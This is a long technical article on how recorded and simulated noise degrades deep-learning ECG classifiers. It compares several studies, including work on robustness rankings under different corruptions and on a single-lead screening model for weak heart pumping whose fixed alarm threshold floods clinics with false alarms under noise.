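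If the three noises had equal power and simply added together, each would have a third of the mixture's power. The signal-to-noise ratio for each noise alone would then be 4.8 dB higher than for the mixture, or between about 10 and 15 dB. In practice, the noises probably differed in strength.

The table therefore can't show which noises do more harm at equal strength. Electrode motion alone did as much damage as the whole mixture, though the total noise was probably lower. The electrode motion recording also contains drift and muscle noise, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of electrode motion.

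Baseline wander also interfered less because the attractor method cancels slow drift by design, and some of the ECGs were too short to contain much of it. Filtering does not explain the result, since the team added the noise after the filter.

### Which diagnoses suffered

The scores for each diagnosis, when training and test noise matched, were:

| Diagnosis | Attractor, clean | Attractor, all three noises | Scalogram, clean | Scalogram, all three noises |
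|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Normal | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| ST depression | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

For atrial fibrillation, the choice of picture mattered more than the noise. Venton and colleagues suggest that the fine, irregular waves of fibrillation are easier to see in a scalogram. The attractor also discards the heart rate, which is often high in these patients. ST depression was the hardest diagnosis even without noise, perhaps because it does not always appear in lead II and because filtering can alter the ST segment. Many of the differences between diagnoses are a few hundredths, about as large as the variation between the five rounds, so they are weak evidence that noise harms one diagnosis more than another.

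When the network trained on clean ECGs met noise, the score for normal ECGs fell most. This could mean that the network called many healthy people ill, or that it called many ill people healthy, because F1 counts both errors. Take two imaginary networks, each with an F1 score of 0.60 for the normal class on these 2,678 ECGs:

| | Normal ECGs called abnormal (of 918) | Abnormal ECGs called normal (of 1,760) |
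|---|---|---|
| Network A | 459 | 153 |
| Network B | 92 | 1,009 |

Network A would raise a large number of false alarms in a clinic, and network B would miss more than half of the patients with a heart abnormality. The published scores do not show which of the two the real network resembled.

Bender, Gemke and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Impact of Noise on Deep Learning-Based Classification of Atrial Fibrillation*, ran an existing network on ECGs that human experts had checked for natural noise. Nearly all the harm from noise was in missed diagnoses. The false negative rate was 3.96% for ECGs without a noise label and 7.06% for those with one, while the false positive rate rose only from 0.04% to 0.24%.

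The 2021 experiment also used classes of similar size so that a shortage of examples would not be confused with the effect of noise. Class sizes are rarely this similar in real data. *Single-Lead ECG Arrhythmia Classification Based on Peak-Enhanced Attention Network* reports that simulated noise reduced performance more for classes with fewer training examples. Noise might therefore affect the classification of a rare condition more than it affected the three in the 2021 experiment.

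### How much noise to train on

The 2021 experiment used only one range of noise levels, so it couldn't show how much noise a training set should contain. Venton and Aston repeated it in *Investigating the Robustness of Deep Learning to Electrocardiogram Noise*, using scalograms of the same ECGs at three ranges of noise levels: 10 to 15 dB, 5 to 10 dB and 0 to 5 dB.

According to the study's abstract, the network trained on clean ECGs scored 0.80 on clean ECGs and 0.57 on the noisiest, though the second figure is nearer 0.5 in the full paper. The network trained on the noisiest ECGs scored about 0.76 at every noise level, but only 0.73 on clean ECGs. Venton and Aston also trained networks on intermediate noise levels but report results only for the extremes, which they describe as representative. The study therefore doesn't show how much training noise works best.

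The kind of noise also mattered. For a second set of tests, the researchers kept what their filter had removed from each hospital ECG, amplified it and added it back. With this noise, the clean-trained network's score fell by only about 0.1 from the cleanest to the noisiest ECGs, compared with about 0.3 for the MIT-BIH noise. Training on noise helped a network only with the kind of noise used in training. When a network trained on the noisiest version of one kind was tested on the other, its scores followed much the same pattern as those of a network trained on clean ECGs.

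The researchers offer two explanations for the milder effect of the hospital noise. Traces of it may have remained after filtering, so the "clean" network had already been trained on some. Patients lying still in hospital also produce different noise from volunteers moving about. There may be a third reason, because a filter that alters the ST segment also removes part of the heart's signal. Adding the removed part back could have given the network information about the diagnosis.

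A training set can also mix several noise levels. In *A Tiny Transformer for Low-Power Arrhythmia Classification on Microcontrollers*, Busia, Scrugli and colleagues (2024) tested this on a small heartbeat classifier for wearable devices. They trained versions on clean beats, on beats with electrode motion noise at 24, 10 or 3 dB, and on a mixture of all four conditions. At 3 dB, the version trained on clean beats lost almost 8 percentage points of accuracy, while the version trained on the mixture lost less than 1.2. On clean beats, the mixture-trained version was only 0.02 points less accurate than the best result.

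With mixed training, accuracy fell only from 99.07% on clean beats to 98.65% on a test set with mixed noise. But about 90% of the beats were normal, so accuracy mostly reflects how well a program handles those. Sensitivity fell more, from 89% to 84% for supraventricular beats and from 79% to 71% for fusion beats. The researchers also divided the beats at random, so beats from the same patient appeared in both training and testing, which makes the task easier than classifying beats from a new patient.

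Developers now often vary the noise in this way. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026) studies programs that decide whether a defibrillator should give a shock. It adds noise to 70% of its training segments, at a random level between 3 and 20 dB. The noise always includes electrode motion, and sometimes also baseline wander, muscle artifact, or both.

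Adding noise during training doesn't always help, however. *Assessing the Impact of Downsampled ECGs and Alternative Loss Functions* trained twelve-lead classifiers with random noise and artificial baseline wander and found no significant improvement.

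## How the choice of corruption decides which ECG model looks robust

Venton and Aston found that training on one kind of noise helps little with another. The choice of corruptions and their strength may likewise decide which model looks most robust, yet studies that compare several models often test only two or three corruptions, each at a single strength. *TRACE*, from September 2026, shows how much this choice can matter.

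### Ten models and three corruptions

The paper introduces a diagnostic network, also called TRACE, and compares it with nine others on three public collections of twelve-lead ECGs. One of these, PTB-XL, supplied 2,013 test recordings with five possible labels: normal, heart attack, changes in the ST segment or T wave, conduction fault, and thickened heart muscle. The researchers trained eight of the models three times each, from different random starting points. The other two, ECGFounder and HeartLang, are foundation models that other teams had already trained on large general collections (over ten million ECGs for ECGFounder). The researchers left them unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on their output.

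They tested every model on clean recordings and on three corrupted versions: one with random noise in all leads, one with a slow sine wave (0.2 hertz) in all leads, and one with two randomly chosen leads set to zero. With the alarm thresholds fixed on clean recordings, the macro F1 scores on PTB-XL were:

| Model | Clean | Random noise | Slow drift | Two leads missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
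| ResNet1D | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| ConceptBottleneck | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Inception1D | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| FCN | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| ECGFounder | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Transformer1D | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| MAE | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| HeartLang | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The models' scores on clean recordings differ by at most 0.05, and random noise hardly changes them. Under drift, the gap between the best and worst models grows to 0.45. ECGFounder rises from sixth place to first and SimCLR from last to third, while ResNet1D falls from second to eighth. Some of these positions are uncertain because Inception1D's drift score had a standard deviation of 0.10 across its three training runs.

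According to the paper, drift is the only condition that reorders the eight models trained in the study. It is the only one that takes TRACE out of first place among them on PTB-XL and on Georgia, another of the collections. But other corruptions also change the lower rankings. On Georgia, random noise alone moves Inception1D from third of the ten models to last. On PTB-XL, losing two leads drops ResNet1D from second to eighth, as drift does.

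The ranking also depends on whether "robust" means a high score or a small drop in score. With two leads missing, TRACE scores highest on PTB-XL, but its score drops by 0.05, while MAE's drops by only 0.02. MAE was trained partly to reconstruct hidden pieces of ECGs, which may have prepared it for missing leads.

The researchers attribute TRACE's robustness to its separate pathways for problems of blood supply, heart structure and conduction, which they think confine the damage to the pathway that the corruption entered. This explanation fits poorly with noise or drift in all twelve leads, because the corruption first reaches an encoder that all three pathways share.

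Where F1 fell, the corruption may have made sick and healthy patients harder to tell apart, or only shifted the scores relative to the fixed threshold. The paper gives AUROC only for clean recordings, so we can't tell which happened.

### Kind or strength

The three corruptions differed widely in strength. Preprocessing had scaled each lead to a standard deviation of 1, so the signal's power is 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a power of 0.2² = 0.04, and a sine wave with an amplitude of 1 has a power of 1²/2 = 0.5. Setting a lead to zero subtracts its whole signal, an error with a power of 1, so zeroing two of the twelve leads gives an average error power of 2/12 ≈ 0.17 per lead.

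| Corruption | Power relative to the signal | Signal-to-noise ratio | Average loss of macro F1 on PTB-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.04 | 14 dB | 0.01 |
| Two leads missing | 0.17 | 8 dB | 0.07 |
| Slow drift | 0.50 | 3 dB | 0.26 |

The drift had 12.5 times the power of the random noise, and the average loss rises with power. Judging by these averages alone, drift might be no more harmful than random noise of the same power.

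The results for individual models show that the kind of disturbance also matters. ECGFounder lost more to the weak noise than to the strong drift on two of the three collections (0.07 against 0.06 on Georgia, and 0.08 against 0.06 on CPSC2018). FCN, a plain convolutional network, lost almost nothing to noise on PTB-XL and 0.44 to drift. If only strength mattered, both models should have lost more to drift.

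The study can't show how much of the reordering comes from each cause, because it tested each corruption at only one strength. A tester could settle this by raising the noise to a standard deviation of 0.71, or lowering the drift to an amplitude of 0.28, and checking whether the models' ranking still changed.

### What preprocessing removes

In normal use, the models in *TRACE* would hardly ever meet this drift. Their preprocessing includes a fourth-order Butterworth filter, which weakens frequencies below 0.5 hertz. The program runs it forwards and then backwards over the recording, so the fraction of a 0.2 hertz wave that remains is

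1 / (1 + (0.5/0.2)⁸) ≈ 1/1,500

The test bypassed this filter, so models trained on filtered ECGs were tested on a frequency that was nearly absent from their training data. The drift scores therefore apply to a hospital where the filter is missing or has failed. ECGFounder may have done better because of its earlier training on other data, but HeartLang also had such training and did worst.

*DeepArrhythmia* added its noise before the filter and found the opposite, that drift did less harm than random (Gaussian) noise. Its heartbeat classifier is built around a language model that calls separate tools to locate and measure beats. Both kinds of noise were tested at the same four levels, from 24 to 6 dB. At 6 dB, Gaussian noise lowered macro F1 from 0.56 to 0.49, while drift lowered it only to 0.54. The two papers' results for drift may differ mainly because they added it at different points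 in the processing.

Lowering the sampling rate can also remove noise. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* tests a network called DCGCNet with simulated muscle noise between 20 and 250 hertz. But the network takes ECGs at 250 samples per second, which cannot carry frequencies above 125 hertz. If the researchers added the noise to the original recordings, at 500 samples per second, the conversion would have removed more than half of the noise power. A stated signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB would then be about 13 dB at the network's input.

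### Why random noise is a poor substitute for electrode motion

*TRACE* presents its random noise as a model of poor electrode contact, but Gaussian noise spreads its power evenly over all frequencies up to 250 Hz, half the sampling rate. Most of the ECG lies below 35 Hz, where only 14% of the noise power falls. In that range, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 22 dB, compared with 14 dB across all frequencies.

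A network can remove much of the remaining noise by averaging neighbouring samples. Averaging ten samples, or 20 milliseconds of signal, reduces the noise from 0.2 to 0.06 and leaves most of the QRS complex intact, since a normal one lasts four or five times as long. The noise is also independent across leads, so combining them cancels more of it. This probably explains why most models lost so little performance.

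Electrode motion has much of its power at the same frequencies as the heartbeat, so averaging doesn't remove it. A single arm electrode contributes to many leads, so its movement disturbs them all at once. Muscle noise is also harder to deal with than a steady random signal. *Preprocessing and Denoising Techniques for Electrocardiography and Magnetocardiography* identifies its changing character as the main obstacle to removal, and reports that one common type of filter can distort the signal where the frequencies of noise and heartbeat overlap.

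*DeepArrhythmia* also left the false detections that electrode motion causes out of its noise test, because it kept every beat at its position in the clean recording. The classifier therefore always had correct timing, and the noise affected only the shape of the beats. At 6 dB of Gaussian noise, F1 fell only from 0.92 to 0.90 for normal beats, but from 0.85 to 0.76 for ventricular beats, which the classifier recognises largely by their shape. Scores for the rarer supraventricular and fusion beats also dropped.

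In a separate test, the researchers altered the beat positions without adding noise. Shifting supraventricular beats by 17 to 83 milliseconds lowered F1 for those beats by 0.26. Inserting false beats lowered F1 for the genuine supraventricular beats by 0.30, and the program labelled 63% of the false beats as abnormal. Electrode motion can shift beats, distort their shape and add false ones at once, so it would probably do more harm than the Gaussian noise test suggests.

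Replacing Gaussian noise with a more realistic corruption does not always change which model performs best. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG* compares three methods of combining the outputs of two networks. The same method performed best under Gaussian noise and under recorded drift, muscle noise and electrode motion, all between 15 and 0 dB. But all three methods used the same two networks, so their responses to noise were less likely to differ than those of the ten models in *TRACE*.

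### A "clinically relevant" level

At the 10 dB level that its developers call clinically relevant, DCGCNet lost little performance, and it had a higher AUROC than RawECGNet, the only model it was compared with, under every type of noise tested. But it is unclear how strong the noise was. The main text defines the level as the ratio of the noise's amplitude to the ECG's and equates 10 dB with a ratio of 0.32, whereas a figure caption gives the ratio relative to the ECG's peak-to-peak amplitude (the distance from its lowest to its highest point).

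For an ECG with a peak-to-peak amplitude of 1 millivolt and a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.2 millivolts, a noise-to-ECG amplitude ratio of 0.32 could mean three different signal-to-noise ratios. If both amplitudes are root-mean-square, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10 dB. If both are peak-to-peak, it is 5 dB for a sine wave of drift or mains hum. If the sine wave's amplitude is 0.32 times the ECG's peak-to-peak amplitude, it is −1 dB. These figures all use average power, and the QRS-based definition in *nst* would give different ones.

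### When a model has trained on the test noise

The researchers also trained DCGCNet on noise similar to that in the test. They added Gaussian noise and slow drift to its training ECGs and trained it to extract the same features from the clean and noisy versions. The training drift had frequencies between 0.05 and 0.3 hertz, and the test drift consisted of sine waves below 0.3 hertz. The paper lists the conditions shared by DCGCNet and the comparison models, including preprocessing and optimiser settings, but does not mention training noise. RawECGNet may therefore not have been trained on these disturbances.

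In *TolerantECG*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained a foundation model on corrupted copies of about 800,000 ECGs. One network received heavily corrupted copies and was trained to match the output of a second network that received only lightly corrupted ones. The heavy corruption was either missing leads or noise from the MIT-BIH recordings at −10 to 0 dB. The team then trained the model further on a mixture of clean and corrupted ECGs from PTB-XL and tested it on new ECGs corrupted in the same way.

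On the full set of 71 PTB-XL labels, AUROC fell from 0.915 on clean ECGs to 0.912 on noisy ones, a surprisingly small loss when the noise has up to ten times the power of the signal. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG* avoided signal-to-noise ratios below 0 dB because it considered the heartbeat unrecognisable there. One likely reason for the small loss is that each lead apparently had an even chance of receiving noise, so about six of the twelve stayed clean.

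The choice of corruption can change whether TolerantECG looks more robust than ECG-FM, a rival foundation model designed to handle missing leads. Nguyen and colleagues trained both models further on the same corrupted ECGs and tested them on six sets of labels. They also measured average precision, which summarises positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity. By this measure, ECG-FM did best on five of the six sets when leads were missing, and TolerantECG on five of the six when the ECGs were noisy. Each model did best on a corruption that its designers had prepared it for, though the two also differ in other ways.

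Nguyen and colleagues took all their added noise from the same MIT-BIH recordings, in both training and testing, so their results don't show how the model would handle noise from a different source, such as a smartwatch. They acknowledge that their training covers only three types of noise.

### Keeping the test set fixed

*TrustFlow-ECG*, from November 2026, has a more careful design. Its program removes noise from an ECG and estimates whether the result is reliable enough to use, but doesn't diagnose disease. The study splits the ECGs by record, so no record appears in both training and testing. Because the 48 records come from 47 people, this is nearly a split by patient. By contrast, *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG* reports an 80–20 split but not whether it kept patients apart, so its scores may be too high even on recordings without added noise.

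The researchers also fixed the list of 4,000 noisy test windows in advance, so every model is tested on the same heartbeats with the same noise, and none scores higher because it got easier windows. Other teams could repeat the test exactly if they had the list. For a second test, the researchers made 9,675 noisy windows from 387 PTB-XL records, using the same artifact types and noise levels. Without retraining or adjustment, the program predicted its own failures with an AUROC of 0.87 on these windows, compared with 0.91 on the first set.

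Even with a fixed list of corruptions, the results depend on which kinds of noise the list includes. One fifth of the windows in the main test contain artificial mains hum. Without those windows, the program's average error rises from 0.185 to 0.229, which implies that it removed the hum almost perfectly. It would have looked better if the list had contained more hum and less electrode motion.

*TrustFlow-ECG* divides the ECGs by record but does not describe a similar division of the noise, so the program may have trained on the same stretches of noise that appear in the test. The researchers leave naturally noisy recordings to future work because such recordings have no clean version to measure the error against.

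## A heart-failure screening model with its alarm threshold fixed

*TRACE* reported AUROC only for clean recordings, so it couldn't show whether corruption had mixed the scores of sick and healthy patients together or only moved them past a fixed threshold. An earlier study from Yale University, *Detection of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from single-lead electrocardiography* (Khunte, Sangha and colleagues, 2023), reported both AUROC and error rates for noisy recordings. It tested two versions of a program that screens for weak pumping of the heart.

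Doctors measure how well the heart pumps by the ejection fraction, the share of blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat. In the study, an ejection fraction below 40% counts as left ventricular systolic dysfunction, a condition that raises the risk of heart failure more than eightfold. Many people have no symptoms at first, and the standard test, an ultrasound scan, costs too much to offer to everyone. Doctors could decide whom to scan by using a program that picks out likely cases from ECGs recorded on a watch or handheld device.

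### Two models and eight kinds of noise

The team used 385,601 hospital ECGs from 116,210 patients, each with an ultrasound scan within 15 days. They kept only each ECG's lead I, which measures the voltage between the two arms and is the lead that wearable devices usually record. They divided the patients into groups for training (85%), validation (5%) and testing (10%).

Both models are convolutional networks of the same design. The standard model learned from the hospital ECGs as they were. The other learned from ECGs with added noise, and each ECG appeared twice in its training set. To make this noise, the team filtered five minutes of Gaussian noise into four frequency bands:

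| Band | Disturbance it imitates |
|---|---|
| 3–12 Hz | Movement caused by tremor |
| 12–50 Hz | Lower-frequency muscle activity |
| 50–100 Hz | Electrode motion and mains hum |
| 100–150 Hz | Higher-frequency muscle activity and mains hum |

Each time the software used an ECG in training, it randomly chose a band, a ten-second stretch of noise and a signal-to-noise ratio (0.5, 0.75, 1 or 1.25).

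The test used four other noises: the three MIT-BIH recordings and the noise from a handheld recorder, the KardiaMobile 6L. The noise-trained model's training included none of them, which makes this a harder test than the one used for TolerantECG. The test also paired each ECG with the same segment of each noise throughout, so both models classified identical recordings.

The handheld noise is only 30 seconds long and probably contains some of the heartbeat. To extract it, the team split the recording into its component frequencies, chose a strength cutoff by hand, and kept the frequencies weaker than the cutoff as noise. But a QRS complex is so brief that its energy spreads over many frequencies, some of them weak enough to be counted as noise. This may be one reason the handheld noise lowered the standard model's AUROC more than any other noise did.

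The team also seems to have added the test noise after filtering. Their preprocessing subtracts a one-second running median, which removes most slow drift, yet baseline wander greatly reduced the standard model's performance. A device that filtered its recordings the same way would probably be less affected by drift than the results suggest.

Finally, the team set each model's alarm threshold at the score that gave a sensitivity of 0.90 on the validation ECGs without added noise. They kept these thresholds for every noisy test.

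### What a ratio of 0.5 means

The heaviest noise in the test had a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5. The Methods section doesn't specify whether this is a ratio of powers or of amplitudes, and both are in use. In its entry *signal-to-noise ratio*, IUPAC, the international chemistry body, defines it as a ratio of powers but notes that people often calculate it from root-mean-square amplitudes.

If the signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5 is a power ratio, it equals −3 dB, and the noise has 1.4 times the amplitude of the ECG. If it is an amplitude ratio, it equals −6 dB, and the noise has twice the amplitude. The paper's description, "twice as much noise as signal", fits either reading. A power ratio is more likely, because the paper cites Don Johnson's encyclopedia article on signal-to-noise ratio, and the copy on EncycloSearch defines the ratio as signal power divided by noise power.

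Comparisons within the study hold either way, since both models were tested with the same noise. The uncertainty matters for judging whether a particular watch's recordings are as noisy as the test recordings. Even under the power reading, the noise level is hard to compare with that of the MIT-BIH test files, because *nst* defines the ratio differently and could put the same noise at about +2 dB.

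### From 286 false alarms to 797

The handheld noise at a ratio of 0.5 lowered the standard model's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.72. Its specificity fell from 0.69 to 0.13, while its sensitivity rose from 0.91 to 0.97. (These figures come from the paper's tables. One sentence in its text swaps the standard model's sensitivity and specificity on clean ECGs.)

To turn these rates into numbers of people, we need to know how common the condition was in the test set. The clean results imply it:

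prevalence odds = PPV/(1 − PPV) × (1 − specificity)/sensitivity = (0.207/0.793) × (0.312/0.910) ≈ 0.09

Odds of 0.09 correspond to a prevalence of 8.2%, or 82 people in 1,000. The share in the full dataset was higher, at 14.8% of ECGs. The team may have tested only one ECG per patient, which would lower the share because sicker patients tend to have more ECGs.

| Per 1,000 people | Clean ECGs | Handheld noise |
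|---|---|---|
| With the condition, flagged | 75 | 80 |
| With the condition, missed | 7 | 2 |
| Without the condition, flagged | 286 | 797 |
| Without the condition, not flagged | 632 | 121 |

This is alarm flooding. The program finds five more people with the condition but also sends 511 more people without it for a scan they don't need. In total it flags 877 out of 1,000 people, so a clinic could scan everyone with little more effort.

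The rise in sensitivity does not show that the model is robust, because any program can reach a sensitivity of 1 by flagging everybody. A fairer test compares the model with picking the same number of people at random. On clean ECGs, the model flags 361 people and finds 75 of the 82 with the condition, about 45 more than random selection would. Under noise, it flags 877 people and finds 80, but random selection would find about 72, so the model's advantage falls to about 8.

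A negative result also became less reassuring, despite the higher sensitivity. Among the people the program left unflagged, 1.2% had the condition when the ECGs were clean and 1.9% when they were noisy. The program missed fewer people under noise, but the percentage rose because it left far fewer people unflagged, 123 instead of 639.

The false-alarm problem would be worse in the general population, where weak pumping is much rarer than among hospital patients whose doctors had ordered a heart scan. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Reply*, cite a screening study of people without symptoms in which only 32, or 0.054%, had the condition. At that rate, 54 of every 100,000 people would have it. If the Yale model's error rates stayed the same in this population, screening 100,000 people would raise about 31,000 false alarms if their ECGs were clean and 87,000 if they were noisy.

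### How a shift in the scores produces false alarms

If noise raises every score by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change. But specificity falls because many people without the condition now score above the fixed threshold, and sensitivity rises because a few people with the condition who had scored just below the threshold now cross it too.

In practice noise can do two things at once, shifting the scores and mixing the groups. The published figures allow a rough estimate of each. Assume that the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is then

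d = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it.

For the standard model, d is 1.34 + 0.49 = 1.83 on clean ECGs and 1.91 − 1.12 = 0.79 under handheld noise, so the groups are much closer together under noise. The second term also shows the shift, with the average person without the condition scoring 0.49 standard deviations below the threshold on clean ECGs and 1.12 above it under noise. These assumptions predict AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.71, close to the published 0.90 and 0.72.

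The study doesn't explain why the scores went up instead of down. Noise may imitate features that the network associates with a weak heart. *Single lead electrocardiographic detection of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Mayourian, Asztalos and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar program, built for children and for people born with heart defects, that relied on wide QRS complexes and low T waves, among other features. Noise could blur the edges of a QRS complex and hide a T wave. Noise can also lower scores and make a program miss cases, as happened with some seizure detectors.

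### What training with added noise fixed

The noise-trained model did much better. The table compares the two models at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5.

| Noise | Standard: AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Noise-trained: AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Handheld recorder | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
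| Electrode motion | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Muscle artifact | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Baseline wander | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Training with noise barely reduced the model's performance on clean ECGs, but it lowered the attractor network's F1 score by 0.10 in the experiment by Venton and colleagues. They retrained only the final layer of a network built for photographs, whereas the Yale team trained its whole network on far more ECGs. Either difference could explain the Yale team's better result.

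Training on artificial noise also helped with recorded noise of other kinds. It even helped with baseline wander, although the training noise contained nothing below 3 Hz. That goes against Venton and Aston's finding that training on one kind of noise helps little with another. The four bands may have given the Yale network enough variety to learn to ignore disturbances in general.

But the AUROC column makes the noise-trained model look steadier than it was. With electrode motion, AUROC fell only from 0.90 to 0.86, while specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.40. False alarms rose from 297 to 555 per 1,000 people, so a clinic would have to arrange 258 more unnecessary scans.

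Two other results in the table show the same pattern. The noise-trained model had an AUROC of 0.871 under both handheld noise and muscle artifact, but it raised 438 false alarms per 1,000 people with handheld noise and 360 with muscle artifact. The standard model's AUROC was lowest with handheld noise, but its specificity was lowest with electrode motion.

Electrode motion was probably the hardest noise for the noise-trained model because it was poorly simulated in training. The team simulated it with Gaussian noise between 50 and 100 Hz, which lies above most of the heartbeat's frequencies and lacks the beat-like spikes of real electrode motion. Training on noise with such spikes might have closed more of the gap.

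The team's own robustness check didn't reveal the problem. For 1,000 test ECGs, they compared the output of each network's last hidden layer with and without noise, and plotted the results in two dimensions. The clean and noisy ECGs formed separate clusters for the standard model but overlapped for the noise-trained model, and the team concluded that the noise-trained model's predictions were more resilient. That was correct, but an overlap in such a plot doesn't mean that the scores stayed on the same side of the threshold. The distances they measured between the clean and noisy outputs were more informative. In the noise-trained model, electrode motion caused the largest displacement and baseline wander the smallest, the same order as the losses of specificity.

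### How much a new threshold would recover

The bell-curve estimate also gives a rough idea of what would happen if someone reset the threshold for the noisy ECGs, to bring sensitivity back to its clean level:

| Model and noise | Specificity, clean | Specificity under noise, old threshold | Specificity under noise, new threshold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, handheld recorder | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
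| Noise-trained, handheld recorder | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Noise-trained, electrode motion | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

The standard model would still be nearly useless, because most of its loss came from the two groups' scores mixing together. The noise-trained model would recover about two-thirds of what it lost under either type of noise. Training with noise had preserved most of its ability to rank patients but had not stopped noise from shifting their scores.

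The standard model needs retraining, because a new threshold can't restore information that the network fails to extract. The noise-trained model mainly needs a threshold that suits the recordings it receives. AUROC doesn't measure how far off the old threshold is, but the group's later review, *Leveraging AI-enhanced digital health with consumer devices for scalable cardiovascular screening*, summarizes the noise-trained model by its AUROC of 0.87 on noisy ECGs.

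### The same problem in other programs

A Korean program that uses all twelve leads has a milder version of the fault. *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 681 patients with six kinds of artificial noise, using a threshold from earlier work. AUROC was 0.97 on clean ECGs and stayed at 0.95 or above with every kind of noise. But simulated muscle noise lowered specificity from 0.94 to 0.85, which raised the number of false alarms among the 583 patients without the condition from about 35 to 89. The share of alarms that were correct fell from 72% to 51%.

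A threshold can also fail without added noise when a program is used on different patients or equipment. The review *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* cites a death-prediction program with a specificity of 75.8% at the hospital that developed it and 32.8% in the UK Biobank, a large study of British volunteers. Specificity doesn't depend directly on how common an outcome is, so a difference in death rates alone wouldn't explain the drop.

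### Choosing a threshold for noisy recordings

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on noisy validation data, as Mayourian and colleagues appear to have done. They used the Yale team's four noise bands, and the validation ECGs for their noise-trained model seem to have had the same kind of noise as the training and test ECGs. They aimed for 95% sensitivity and got 91–92% in testing at two hospitals, so the threshold carried over fairly well.

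Their results also show how robust a model can look when it is tested on the same kind of noise it was trained on. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5, their model trained without noise had an AUROC of 0.44, worse than guessing, while the noise-trained one stayed at 0.91, about the same as without noise. Because training and testing used the same four bands, these results give little evidence of how the model would handle noise from a real watch. The Yale test gives better evidence because its noises were not used in training.

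A threshold that suits noisy ECGs will also be too high for clean ones. Suppose a clinic raised the noise-trained model's threshold to bring its sensitivity under electrode motion back to the usual level. If noise changed the average scores but not their spread, sensitivity on clean ECGs would drop from 0.92 to about 0.83. The program would then find 68 instead of 76 of the 82 people with the condition. Wearers sometimes sit still and sometimes move, so no single threshold suits all their recordings.

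Correcting the scores themselves has the same limit. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) found that a public ECG program ranked patients fairly well but greatly overstated their risk. Its predicted probability of a reduced ejection fraction averaged 40%, but only 16% of the patients had one. The researchers largely corrected the risk estimates by shifting all the scores for each condition by a fixed amount, calculated from how common that condition was in the training data. This worked because the error was much the same for everyone. But noise varies from one recording to the next, so a fixed correction would be too large for some ECGs and too small for others.

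A program could instead measure the noise in each ECG and adjust the threshold to match, or ask for a new recording when the noise is too strong. To set those adjustments, a developer would need noisy ECGs from people whose ejection fraction is known. *Source-Only Transportability of Engineered ECG Features for Healthy-Versus-Myocardial Infarction Classification* shows a similar need for labeled data in a program that detects heart attacks. On another collection of ECGs, a new threshold raised the average of the program's sensitivity and specificity from 0.58 to 0.68, but choosing that threshold required the new patients' diagnoses.

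All of the Yale team's test ECGs came from hospital machines rather than wearable devices, and the team acknowledges that a wearable device may add its own noise, which none of their recordings represent. A later study tested a program on ECGs recorded with smartwatches.

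## Real smartwatch recordings: 600 volunteers and the unreadable traces

After the 2023 model for detecting weak pumping, the Yale group built a broader program called ADAPT-HEART. It screens for structural heart disease, meaning faults in the heart's muscle or valves rather than its rhythm. In November 2025 the group reported how such a program performed on smartwatch ECGs, which contained whatever noise the watch and its wearer produced.

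### One score for several diseases

In *Development and multinational validation of an ensemble deep learning algorithm*, Aminorroaya, Ribeiro and Oikonomou (2025) describe training ADAPT-HEART on lead I of 266,740 hospital ECGs from 99,205 patients who had also had a heart ultrasound. A patient counts as ill if the ultrasound shows an ejection fraction below 40%, moderate or severe disease of a valve on the left side of the heart, or severe thickening of the left ventricle. More of the people screened count as ill when all three conditions are included, so a larger share of the alarms should be correct.

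Six neural networks each estimate the probability of one condition or group of conditions. A final model combines their outputs with the patient's age and sex, which noise can't corrupt. In *Scalable screening for structural heart disease*, an editorial about the program, Antoniades and Chan (2025) say that one in ten people aged 65 or older has moderate or severe valve disease. Age alone therefore helps rank patients, and the program would probably do better than chance even if the ECG were pure noise.

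The team added artificial noise to the training ECGs, as in 2023, but not to the test ECGs in the journal paper. AUROC was 0.88 at the hospital that supplied the training data, 0.85 to 0.89 at four community hospitals, and 0.86 in ELSA-Brasil, a Brazilian population study in which only 2.9% of participants had one of the diseases. These are good results on new patients, but they all come from hospital-style ECGs and don't show how well the model handles noise.

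Antoniades and Chan doubt that the artificial noise matches the kinds and amounts of noise in real devices. They also point out that many mobile devices filter the signal to varying degrees, which can profoundly alter it before a diagnostic program receives it. They call for tests on real recordings from a variety of wearable devices.

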